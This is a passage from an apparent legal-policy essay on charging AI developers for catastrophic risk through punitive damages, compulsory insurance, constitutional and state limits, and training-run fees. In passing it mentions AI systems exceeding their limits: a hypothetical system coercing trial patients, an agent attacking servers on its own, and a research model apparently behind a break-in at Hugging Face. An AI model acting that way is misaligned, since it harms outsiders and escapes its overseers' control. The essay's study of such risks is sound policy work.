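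The regulator would then have to judge only what a system could do, which is easier to test than what it will do. The insurer would judge how likely the harm was. Two equally capable systems might both need $10 billion of cover, but the premium would be $2.5 billion for one with a 20% chance of an incident and $250 million for one with a 2% chance. A program that could do at most $1 million of damage would need very little cover, so a small company could still afford to release it.

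*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives more reasons for compulsory cover. An insurer's research arm funded the report, and several of the authors work for the insurer or its research arm. The report contrasts AI agents with self-driving cars, which should become less risky as they improve and whose makers can mostly pay for the accidents they cause. The risks from agents include disasters affecting a whole society, vary greatly between products, and are likely to grow with capability. Many AI developers are also start-ups that couldn't pay a large judgment. Having to buy insurance may draw managers' attention to harms they would otherwise dismiss.

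Weil expects the insurance requirement to restrain developers that don't expect many warning shots. It will if they are wrong, but if they are right, an accurate insurer won't expect many claims either. When *q* is 1%, a $10 billion policy has expected claims of $100 million and costs $125 million with the same 25% margin. Insurers often charge much more than their expected claims for rare, very large losses, but even a $500 million premium would be only a quarter of the $2 billion risk. Testing wouldn't reduce the premium, because even half the correct award would far exceed the policy limit.

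An insurer has a financial reason to be cautious only about losses it might have to pay, so it would not charge for extinction itself, for which it would never receive a claim. Compulsory insurance can therefore correct a developer's mistaken belief that lawsuits are unlikely, but it can't make up for the missing claims if smaller harms really are unlikely to come before a catastrophe.

### States that forbid insurance of punitive damages

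The $2.5 billion premium assumes that an insurer may legally cover punitive damages, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, forbids it. The leading case is *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999). PPG had to pay $1 million in punitive damages in a lawsuit that its insurer had failed to settle. It sued the insurer for the money, arguing in effect that a settlement would have spared it the award. The California Supreme Court ruled against PPG by four votes to three, so the ban applies even when an insurer is accused of wrongly refusing to settle.

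The law firm Horvitz & Levy gives two foundations for California's rule against insuring punitive damages in *Op-Ed Contends That Punitive Damages Are Insurable In California* (2009). Section 533 of the state's Insurance Code exempts insurers from liability for a policyholder's wilful acts. In *Peterson v. Superior Court* (1982), the state's Supreme Court interpreted that section and held that public policy forbids cover for punitive damages.

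New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took a similar position in *Home Insurance Co. v. American Home Products Corp.* (1990). It refused to make an insurer cover punitive damages awarded in Illinois, so a company subject to New York's rule can't count on avoiding it when victims sue in another state. The usual argument for such bans is that punitive damages don't serve their purpose if someone else pays them.

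Other states disagree, though counts of them vary. The insurer Chubb reported in about 2017 that around 23 states generally allowed this insurance, while at least 20 barred it for awards made directly against the policyholder. *Navigating Punitive Damages*, an undated guide from the insurance broker Newfront, counts 26 states that generally allow it and eight more that allow it only for vicarious liability, meaning liability for someone else's conduct, such as an employee's. PropertyCasualty360's *Legal Status of Punitive Damages Insurability* (2016) warns that later rulings may overturn these positions.

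A count of states understates the problem. According to Chubb's *A Deeper Dive into United States Punitive Damages*, most American economic activity takes place in states where the rule is restrictive or unsettled, and by some data those states account for nearly all punitive awards.

Where the ban applies, the insurer in the clinical trial can cover only the patients' compensation. The premium falls from $2.5 billion to $2.5 million, and testing that makes a catastrophe less likely without preventing injuries doesn't reduce it. The managers who put the chance of an incident at 1% would release the system immediately. After an incident, the developer would still have to pay punitive damages from its own money, but its managers don't expect to owe them.

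### Ways round the ban

Legislation is the obvious remedy. Weil notes on AXRP that a statute overrides judge-made rules. Only a statute could make insurance compulsory anyway, and the same statute could declare risk-based punitive damages insurable and require every policy to cover them. In California, it should also say that section 533, which concerns wilful acts, doesn't apply. Weil's damages wouldn't require the developer to have acted wilfully, but without that provision a court might follow the old cases because the award is called "punitive".

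A legislature could also give the charge a more accurate name, such as a catastrophic-risk surcharge, since the award is meant to price a risk and not to punish. The usual objection to insurance is also much weaker if the developer has paid an accurate premium in advance, because the developer has already borne the cost.

Vicarious liability might help without new insurance legislation. Weil and colleagues suggest that courts could treat an AI agent somewhat like an employee and hold the developer liable for what it does. An award based on the agent's conduct might then be insurable in some of the states that forbid insurance for a company's own misconduct. However, Weil's charge is aimed at the developer's own decision to train or release a dangerous system.

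State legislation would also leave disputes about which state's law governs a policy. A federal statute could set one national rule. Some companies have bought punitive-damages cover from offshore insurers, but a state could hardly base a compulsory scheme on policies written abroad to avoid its own ban on such cover.

### The cover on sale in 2026

Even a perfect statute couldn't create the money for this insurance. The chief executive of Testudo, which insures AI risks, says the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist" (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times). Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models.

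OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, five times that amount, and is paying it from its own funds. Weil's figure of $10 billion for the largest insurance policies was therefore far above what the market offers AI companies.

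The table applies the earlier assumptions to these amounts. The last column shows the largest uninsurable risk for which the policy could pay the correct award, assuming a 20% chance of an incident.

| Cover | Premium if released now | Premium after testing | Largest *N* the policy can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | $2 billion |
| $300 million | $75 million | $75 million | $60 million |
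| $50 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $10 million |

With the two smaller policies, the insurer expects to pay out the full limit after any incident, whether or not the developer has done the testing, so it has no reason to offer a discount. Today's policies could cover only small charges. In an example from Weil and colleagues, an agent does $50,000 of damage and creates a 0.001% risk of a $5 trillion disaster. The punitive award is $50 million, which equals Munich Re's limit, but it would be $250 million if the court divided it by a 20% chance of an incident.

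Mainstream insurers are also preparing to withdraw from AI coverage. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-year.

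These filings give insurers the option to exclude AI, but few have used it so far. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers now cover is "silent", meaning the policies neither mention nor exclude it. And most of the filings concern ordinary businesses that use AI, not the companies that build the most capable systems. Still, an insurer that won't cover a company's chatbot is unlikely to offer $10 billion of cover for a frontier model.

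Policies written for AI also have gaps. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems the policyholder can't explain. The black-box exclusion could rule out frontier models altogether, and a policy limited to the declared purpose might not pay when an agent attacks another company's servers on its own. A law requiring cover would have to forbid such terms, or a developer could comply by buying a policy that would never pay for the incidents that matter.

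When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it acknowledged in its registration statement that its existing insurance may not cover all its potential liabilities. In passages quoted by the National Law Review, it also warned that no single insurer may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, and that potentially even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such documents, so this isn't a forecast, but a company trying to attract investors had little reason to exaggerate.

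RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined AI incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. Misinformation was the most common kind of incident, and the lawsuits were mostly about intellectual property. Insurers are therefore learning mainly from wrong answers and copyright disputes, which don't help them much in estimating the chance that a system will escape its developer's control. Insurers also normally rely on most policyholders not having large losses at the same time, and the study identified five ways in which AI could cause losses to accumulate across many kinds of insurance. CSIS gives the example of a faulty model that many unrelated companies use, so that thousands of them claim at once.

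If a legislature required $10 billion of cover in this market, it would in effect ban the systems that needed it. As an example of how powerful an insurance requirement can be, CSIS recalls that in 2012 the United States and its allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from the insurance that most major ports demand, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Weil would accept some delay, since he wants a developer to wait if it can't persuade an insurer that its system is safe. But in 2026 an insurer might refuse because nobody has that much money to commit, which would keep out safe systems along with dangerous ones. A smaller requirement would avoid this but bring little of the charge forward. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses.

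### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer judges the risk accurately and has $10 billion of its own. Without insurance, the testing would save it $1 billion in expected damages. If it bought full cover at a premium that ignored testing, the testing would save it nothing, so it would skip the work.

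An insurer can reduce moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. If the developer had to pay more than 20% of any award itself, the $200 million test would again be worthwhile. But this works only for managers who take the risk seriously. With a 20% share, managers who put the chance of an incident at 1% would expect the test to save them just $10 million. To influence them, the insurer has to see what precautions they take and adjust the premium accordingly.

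Insurers have sometimes done this well. CSIS notes that in 1896 fire insurers founded the association that writes America's model fire codes, and that car insurers fund the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design for decades. The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. CSIS credits insurers with determining much of what companies did about computer security, but says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check policyholders' claims about their security. A study cited by Weil and colleagues found that healthcare organisations that adopted a standard security framework had smaller premium increases. This shows that insurers rewarded the precaution, but it doesn't show that the precaution prevented attacks.

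Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (December 2025) tries to explain why the record is so mixed. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from more AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. He asks whether insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds, and divides the question into two parts.

The first part is whether companies are too careless to begin with. They may be careless because they couldn't pay for the harm they cause, because competitors put pressure on them, or because they are overconfident. If none of this applies, insurance has little to correct. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, and less with small risks and with harm to a company's own customers, who already punish unsafe products by leaving. On this view, insurance would do more to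 prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face than to improve a chatbot's conversations with its users.

The second part is whether insurers can and will reduce the carelessness, which depends on the policyholder, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the market. An insurer can inspect a developer, set safety conditions, charge less for safer systems, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. It can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But insurers may underprice a risk to win customers, or help policyholders avoid lawsuits by complying only on paper and hiding information.

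Underpricing is a particular danger when nobody knows the true risk. Suppose five insurers estimate the expected claims from the clinical trial at $1 billion, $1.5 billion, $2 billion, $2.5 billion and $3 billion. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer will buy from the most optimistic insurer and pay half the correct premium. If a policy were so large that several insurers had to share it, this problem would be smaller, because the more cautious ones would also have to agree to the price.

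An insurer may also prefer the wrong precaution, because insurance passes on whatever incentives the award creates. If the law fixes the award per incident, an insurer would offer a larger discount for the output filter described earlier than for delaying the release, even though the delay removes far more uninsurable risk.

Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer but probably won't unless governments intervene. He recommends requiring developers to insure only against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover the few major developers. It would have no competitors, so it couldn't lose customers to a more optimistic insurer. It would also benefit from safety research that helped all of its members, whereas a developer funding such research alone would pay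 the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers no one else, because this would add no independent judge of the risk. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he used nuclear power as a precedent for compulsory cover, while stressing that insurance could not replace regulation.

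A specialised insurer would need to know much more than developers now publish. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers can't see how companies govern their systems or whether their claimed safety measures exist. The Institute for Law & AI argued in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that disclosure rules would make liability and private contracts work better. An insurer could also demand the records directly. If OpenAI had needed cover to keep testing its agents, an insurer could have required the company to report all of its 80-plus losses of control, and refused to pay for any incident resembling one that OpenAI had concealed.

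A mutual would give developers a reason to check on one another. If five of them shared a $10 billion award equally, each would pay $2 billion for one member's failure. But they would also own the mutual, which would decide how much testing was enough, and all five would want to release their next systems soon. Trout's proposal therefore still needs someone outside the industry to make sure the mutual doesn't set its standards and premiums too low.

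## Whether American law allows such damages

Insurers set premiums according to the awards they expect courts to make, and under present law no American court is likely to make the award Weil proposes. A patient from the clinical trial would have to win the underlying case, prove something close to malice, and then defend an award 200 times her loss against state caps and the US Constitution. State courts could remove the first obstacle themselves. Legislatures would have to remove most of the others, and only the US Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could relax the constitutional limits.

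### Winning the underlying case

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Weil told AXRP that negligence would be hard to prove while nobody knows how to build a safe system, because the patient has to name a precaution that would have prevented her injury. She might win if the developer had skipped a precaution that Anthropic and Google DeepMind routinely took, but she would probably lose if nobody had invented the precaution yet. She also has to prove causation. If she claims that the developer tested too little, she must show that more testing would have prevented her injury.

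Ramakrishnan thinks Weil exaggerates both problems. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. By the same reasoning, releasing a dangerous model can be negligent even if no further precaution was available. He found no case in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behaviour. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, for example, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards. Courts also relax causation rules that would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning.

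Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer negligence from a model's behaviour when the same act by a person would be a crime or an intentional tort. Coercing patients into a drug trial would surely qualify. But the developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful, and the award would have to be larger to account for that. If the trial has a 20% chance of injuring patients and developers win half of such cases, the chance of a judgment (*q*) falls from 20% to 10%, and the correct award doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion.

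A claim can also fail because of the kind of harm involved. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional losses only in narrow circumstances. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, and the customer has no negligence claim. The same limit could rule out damages for some of the near misses Weil most wants to charge for, such as a system scamming people online to build up resources. Ramakrishnan wants courts to borrow from criminal law and the law of intentional torts, so that developers would have a duty to guard against AI agents committing fraud or theft.

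Product liability would help less than its reputation for strictness suggests. It is strict for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its design, but the AI equivalent would be something like shipping a model with the wrong weights. A claim about the design usually requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, so she must still identify what the developer should have done. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product, though a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot was one. Product liability also covers only what a company sells or distributes. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a product claim over that model would probably fail.

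### Treating AI as abnormally dangerous

Weil would avoid these difficulties by extending to AI the strict liability that applies to dynamite and pet tigers. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. Weil argues that training or deploying a system with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals meets the test, and that recognising this would be a modest step for a state court. He doubts that courts will take that step soon, because they have not been persuaded that any software development is abnormally dangerous.

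The rule covers only harms that result from whatever makes the activity dangerous. In the earlier example, patients whom the system coerced could rely on strict liability, while patients who received the wrong dose because the system misread a table might have to prove negligence. That would suit Weil's scheme, since coercion is more closely linked to catastrophe. The rule's limit to "physical harm" suits the scheme less well, because it would probably exclude most scams and many computer break-ins.

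Ramakrishnan doubts that the doctrine fits. Courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, such as gun makers, as opposed to people who use them. The doctrine also requires that the activity be uncommon, but more developers will soon be able to build dangerous models. Developers would then be less likely to be held liable under the doctrine as the danger spread.

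Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, although it can't collect all the benefits. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt himself, it will make the chatbot refuse too often, including when people are trying to take the medicine safely. Weil's remedy is a separate subsidy for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the developer handled this question. A subsidy targeted finely enough to do so would take a lot of expertise to run, and he thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact one. His objection is a strong argument against strict liability for everything a chatbot says. It is much weaker when a system coerces patients or hacks a hospital on its own initiative, because nobody wants a system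 to do those things.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to broad strict liability on different grounds. Many injured people already have insurance. If a patient's health insurer would have paid her hospital bills, making the AI company liable means its insurer covers the same bills, and the public pays for both policies. Strict liability could therefore leave the people it protects worse off if the extra safety is worth less than the extra insurance costs.

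The objection applies mainly to ordinary compensation. People don't buy health insurance against human extinction, and in the clinical trial, compensation is only $10 million of the $2.01 billion charge. But a rule that covered every AI product would produce many small claims and few near misses, so Geistfeld's argument is a good reason to limit strict liability to the most dangerous systems, as Weil proposes.

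Geistfeld is also the Reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law often guide courts. It launched the project in 2024, and such projects usually take years. Geistfeld's article presents only his own views. The project's finished text won't bind courts, but a state judge deciding whether AI is abnormally dangerous would probably consult it.

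### Malice or recklessness

If the patient wins the underlying case, she gets her $100,000. Punitive damages traditionally also require outrageous conduct, meaning an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Weil told AXRP that recklessness is roughly gross negligence, or taking a risk that even a normal unreasonable person wouldn't have taken. Under strict liability, a developer might owe compensation without having done anything unreasonable.

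Weil argues that the requirement doesn't fit the best reason for punitive damages, which is that compensation alone sometimes deters too little. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its system is safe leaves just as much risk uncovered as one that doesn't care. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument in 1998, but courts didn't adopt it, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his.

One reason is that many judges and scholars think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval. On that view, it is wrong to punish a company that was careful but unlucky. Another reason is that a court, unlike a legislature, would find it hard to limit the change to AI. If a court dropped the requirement on the ground that compensation deters too little, the same reasoning would apply to other industries, and Weil agreed that it would be odd to change the rule only for AI.

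A California court couldn't make the change because the requirement is in a statute, section 3294 of the Civil Code, which calls for clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, so its legislature matters more than most.

Some developers might meet the existing standard for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer invites them if it defends a dangerous release by saying it had no way to reduce the risk. In the clinical trial, managers who knew that $200 million of testing would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, and skipped it, could have trouble justifying that decision to a jury. But managers who never asked for the estimate would be in a better position, which gives developers a reason not to ask. Even proof of recklessness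 only makes an award possible and doesn't entitle the patient to a share of *N*.

### What the Constitution allows

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has read this as limiting punitive damages. The table compares the Court's four most relevant cases with the clinical trial.

| Case | Compensation | Punitive award | Ratio | Decision |
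|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Allowed |
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Rejected as too large |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Rejected as too large |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Returned to the state court |
| Clinical trial, for each patient | $100,000 | $20 million | 200 to 1 | |

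*TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993) is the most helpful case for Weil. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that TXO, an oil and gas company, wanted West Virginia land that belonged to a local firm, Alliance, and sued, claiming that Alliance's title was defective. A jury found that TXO had acted in bad faith and awarded Alliance its $19,000 in legal costs plus $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court let the award stand, and the *Supreme Court Review* (1993) concluded that there were apparently few limits on punitive damages.

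In his *TXO* opinion, Justice Stevens compared the $10 million with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked, perhaps several million dollars in royalties. He also quoted a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by chance, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. The $10 in compensation would do little to discourage him from doing it again, so a jury could add thousands of dollars. Weil's reasoning about near misses is very similar.

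When the justices in *TXO* checked whether a jury's punitive damages were excessive, they counted an injury that never happened. The idea behind Weil's formula therefore has a precedent, and he overstates when he writes that there is none for basing punitive damages on counterfactual injuries or unrealised risks. He is right that the formula itself would be new, because the justices did not use the injury to calculate the damages, and nobody multiplied the royalties by the chance that TXO would succeed.

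The later cases are much less favourable. In *BMW v. Gore*, an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it and hadn't told him. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court still found the award grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the plaintiff's actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law set for similar conduct. It estimated that the ratio in *TXO* had been no more than 10 to 1 once potential harm was counted.

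In *State Farm v. Campbell*, an insurer had refused to settle claims against a Utah driver after a fatal crash, which exposed him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The Supreme Court rejected the $145 million punitive award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The Utah court had justified the award partly on the ground that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Polinsky and Shavell make a similar argument, but the Supreme Court said it had little to do with the harm to the plaintiffs. Courts would probably object to dividing an award by *q* for the same reason.

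### Harm to everyone else

*Philip Morris v. Williams* creates the most serious difficulty. The widow of a heavy smoker sued the maker of Marlboro for deceit, and her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other Oregon smokers who had died. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm courts had weighed in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. In *TXO*, Stevens had been willing to consider possible harm to other victims as well, so *Williams* is considerably narrower.

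This removes nearly all of *N*. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, the uninsurable risk at $10 million per life is $80 billion, but the plaintiff's own share is $10. In the clinical trial, the $1 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. If the victims could be anyone in the world, the risk to each patient is worth about 25 cents, but she would receive $20 million under Weil's formula.

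A court is unlikely to count the patient's potential harm in full, even though the royalties were counted that way in *TXO*. TXO was trying to get the royalties, whereas the patient's chance of dying in the catastrophe was about one in 40 million. A lawyer might still argue for counting her potential harm in full, since her death would then count as $10 million and damages of $20 million would be only about twice that.

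*Williams* does let a jury consider the danger to other people when deciding how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was. Evidence about catastrophe could therefore raise an award from, say, twice the patient's loss to nine times that loss. At nine times, the 100 patients would receive $90 million in total, or 4.5% of the correct charge.

The limit would also distort the developer's incentives. If the developer halved the chance of catastrophe, the correct punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, but it would still owe $90 million because the ceiling depends only on the patients' injuries. If it halved the injuries instead, it would save $45 million. The developer would again have no financial reason to do the six months of testing.

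Weil suggested on AXRP that a statute might address much of the Court's concern, because developers would know in advance what they could owe. That would meet part of the objection in *Gore*, which stressed fair notice. A developer could also bring its own experts to dispute *N*. One of the Court's reasons in *Williams* was that a tobacco company can't defend itself over injuries to people outside the lawsuit, some of whom may have known that smoking was dangerous. The future victims of an AI catastrophe have no such individual histories to dispute. The Supreme Court could therefore treat risk-based damages as a different kind of charge. But no state legislature can make it do so, and until the Court did, a developer facing a $2 billion judgment would appeal.

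Justices Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg dissented in *Gore*, *State Farm* and *Williams*, so a differently composed Court could abandon the constitutional limits on punitive damages. Philip Morris, the defendant in *Williams*, still had to pay, because the Oregon court upheld the award again on state-law grounds and the Supreme Court let the award stand.

A legislature could reduce the constitutional risk by fixing the damages itself. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Court allowed a passenger to collect $75 for an overcharge of 66 cents, a ratio of about 114 to 1, because a statute had set the range in advance. Some courts still apply that more lenient test to damages fixed by statute, though nobody has tried it on a sum as large as $100 million per patient. A fixed sum for each incident is therefore the form of Weil's scheme most likely to survive in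 court, but it is also the easiest to game, because it gives a developer the most reason to install an output filter and release the system on time.

### State caps

Many states have their own limits, which can be lower than the constitutional one. Virginia has long capped punitive damages at $350,000. Indiana's cap is three times compensatory damages or $50,000, whichever is greater. Nebraska doesn't allow punitive damages. The table applies these rules to the clinical trial, assuming that all 100 patients sue separately and the incident was certain.

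| Limit | Each patient | All patients | Share of *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $2 billion | 100% |
| Nine times compensation | $900,000 | $90 million | 4.5% |
| Virginia | $350,000 | $35 million | 1.75% |
| Indiana | $300,000 | $30 million | 1.5% |
| Nebraska | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |

State legislatures can repeal the caps they enacted or exempt AI cases from them. Nebraska's ban is harder to remove because its courts base it on the state constitution. California, where the largest developers are based, has no general cap, and neither does New York. But many of those developers' victims will live and sue in other states, where caps may apply.

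### What a death is worth in court

The 0.2% risk is worth $2 billion only if a court values each death at about $10 million. Weil explained on AXRP that a death can lead to two kinds of claim. In a survival action, the estate sues for whatever the victim could have claimed just before dying, such as hospital bills, lost wages and pain. In a wrongful-death action, close relatives sue for what they lost, including money and care. In almost every state, neither claim covers the value of the victim's life to the victim. New Mexico and Connecticut are among the exceptions.

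Weil's damages are supposed to make a developer pay in advance the compensation that a catastrophe's victims could never collect. If that compensation leaves out most of the value of their lives, *N* shrinks. Suppose relatives lose an average of $1 million from each death. Compensation for the clinical trial's catastrophe then falls from $1 trillion to $100 billion, and *N* falls from $2 billion to $200 million. Halving the risk would save the developer only $100 million, so it would skip the $200 million round of testing even if courts applied the rest of Weil's formula perfectly.

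If everyone died quickly and painlessly, a court that followed the existing rules literally would value human extinction at zero, because there would be no hospital bills, no suffering and no bereaved relatives. Weil thinks that no court persuaded by the rest of his argument would do this, and a court could say that risk-based damages measure the whole social loss, not just the missing claims. He would still prefer legislatures to add the value of life to wrongful-death damages, using a figure like the regulators' $10 million. He doesn't expect courts to add it, because wrongful-death claims exist only by statute.

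### Sending part of the award to a safety fund

The AI safety fund that Weil discusses would have precedents, because several states already take a share of punitive damages for public purposes. Indiana puts 75% into a fund for victims of violent crime, and Oregon takes 70%.

At Indiana's rate, the damages from the clinical trial would provide $1.5 billion for safety research and leave each patient with $5 million, still 50 times the value of her injury. The developer would pay the same total, so its incentives wouldn't change. The fund would also make it harder for critics to call the award a lottery prize.

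Settlements could undermine a statute that sends part of an award to a fund. A patient who expects to keep only $5 million of a $20 million award should be willing to settle for $8 million. The developer would save $12 million and the fund would get nothing. The statute could prevent this by taking the same share of settlements, but the parties might then describe most of the money as compensation for the injury, so a judge would have to review each agreement.

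The fund could also create a problem under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989), the Supreme Court held that this ban doesn't restrict punitive damages in a private lawsuit, but only where the government neither brought the case nor had a right to share the award. If three-quarters of the money went to a state fund, the developer could argue that the award was a fine. A fund independent of the state might weaken that argument, though a court would probably ask who had ordered the payment.

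### Bills and laws in 2025 and 2026

None of the recent AI liability measures that Ramakrishnan lists provides for risk-based punitive damages. Most respond to harms that people have already sued over, especially suicides linked to chatbots. California's SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A Florida bill proposed up to $10,000 per violation for minors and their guardians. A Michigan bill would allow punitive damages for minors harmed by companion chatbots, but it doesn't tie those damages to the risk of a larger disaster.

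Other measures would make the underlying case easier to win. Under California's AB 316, the clinical trial's developer couldn't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closer to Weil's position by proposing strict liability for some injuries to people who weren't using the system.

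California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The laws cover some of the same dangers as Weil's scheme, including models that carry out cyberattacks without human supervision, but neither charges a developer for the risk it creates. They could still help a plaintiff, because a developer's published framework is evidence of the dangers it knew about, and victims may learn from an incident report whom to sue.

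Weil still supports the more ambitious version. In a talk at Harvard in February 2026, he combined strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

### Federal law

Congress could enact the scheme nationwide or bar states from trying it. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, supported it because he feared that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that the moratorium would remove the accountability that states were starting to provide and put nothing in its place. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

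In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. The order can't repeal a state's tort law by itself. But a new state statute on AI damages would be an obvious target, while a state court ruling under ordinary tort law would be harder to single out.

Congress might also block these lawsuits without meaning to. Judges sometimes decide that a federal safety law excludes state claims on the same subject or conflicts with them. A developer that followed a federal testing rule could argue that no state jury may penalise it for the risk that remained. Weil would therefore include in any federal AI law a savings clause stating that the law doesn't displace tort liability.

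Weil said on AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that tort reform usually makes it harder. Some of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid of opposing the technology industry. He hopes that after a serious incident, lawmakers will consider bans and moratoriums, and that making developers pay for the risks they create will then look like the moderate choice.

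## Other ways to charge developers for uninsurable risk

Instead of relying on punitive damages, lawmakers could make developers pay for catastrophic risk by charging a fee before training begins, selling the risk to investors, making rival developers share the cost, taxing dangerous systems, or ordering companies to take particular precautions. Perhaps the biggest weakness of Weil's scheme is that it requires a near miss, which none of these alternatives do. But someone still has to set the price, and a price set before anything goes wrong tends to depend on whatever is easiest to measure.

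### A government fee for every training run

The US government backs terrorism insurance and indemnifies nuclear plants, promising to cover damages too large for private insurers. Trout wants a similar programme for AI. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for that training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a large group of experts would estimate how likely those disasters were.

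For the clinical trial system, an accurate fee would be $2 billion, the full uninsurable risk (*N*). The agency wouldn't divide it by the chance of an incident, because every developer would pay whether or not anyone sues. The fee would therefore cover the cunning system that harms nobody until it causes a catastrophe. It could also cover models that developers never intend to release, like the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

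The fee also works better than an award when the developer can't afford to pay for the risk. A developer may go ahead even if it couldn't pay the award, but it can't start training without paying the fee. For a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the fee would be $80 billion, which would in effect prevent the training run until somebody made the system safer.

Trout accepts that the indemnity would be worthless if a disaster also destroyed the government. For such risks, the programme is effectively a tax. The fee would still discourage risky training, because its effect on the developer doesn't depend on a later payout.

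### Paying experts to be honest

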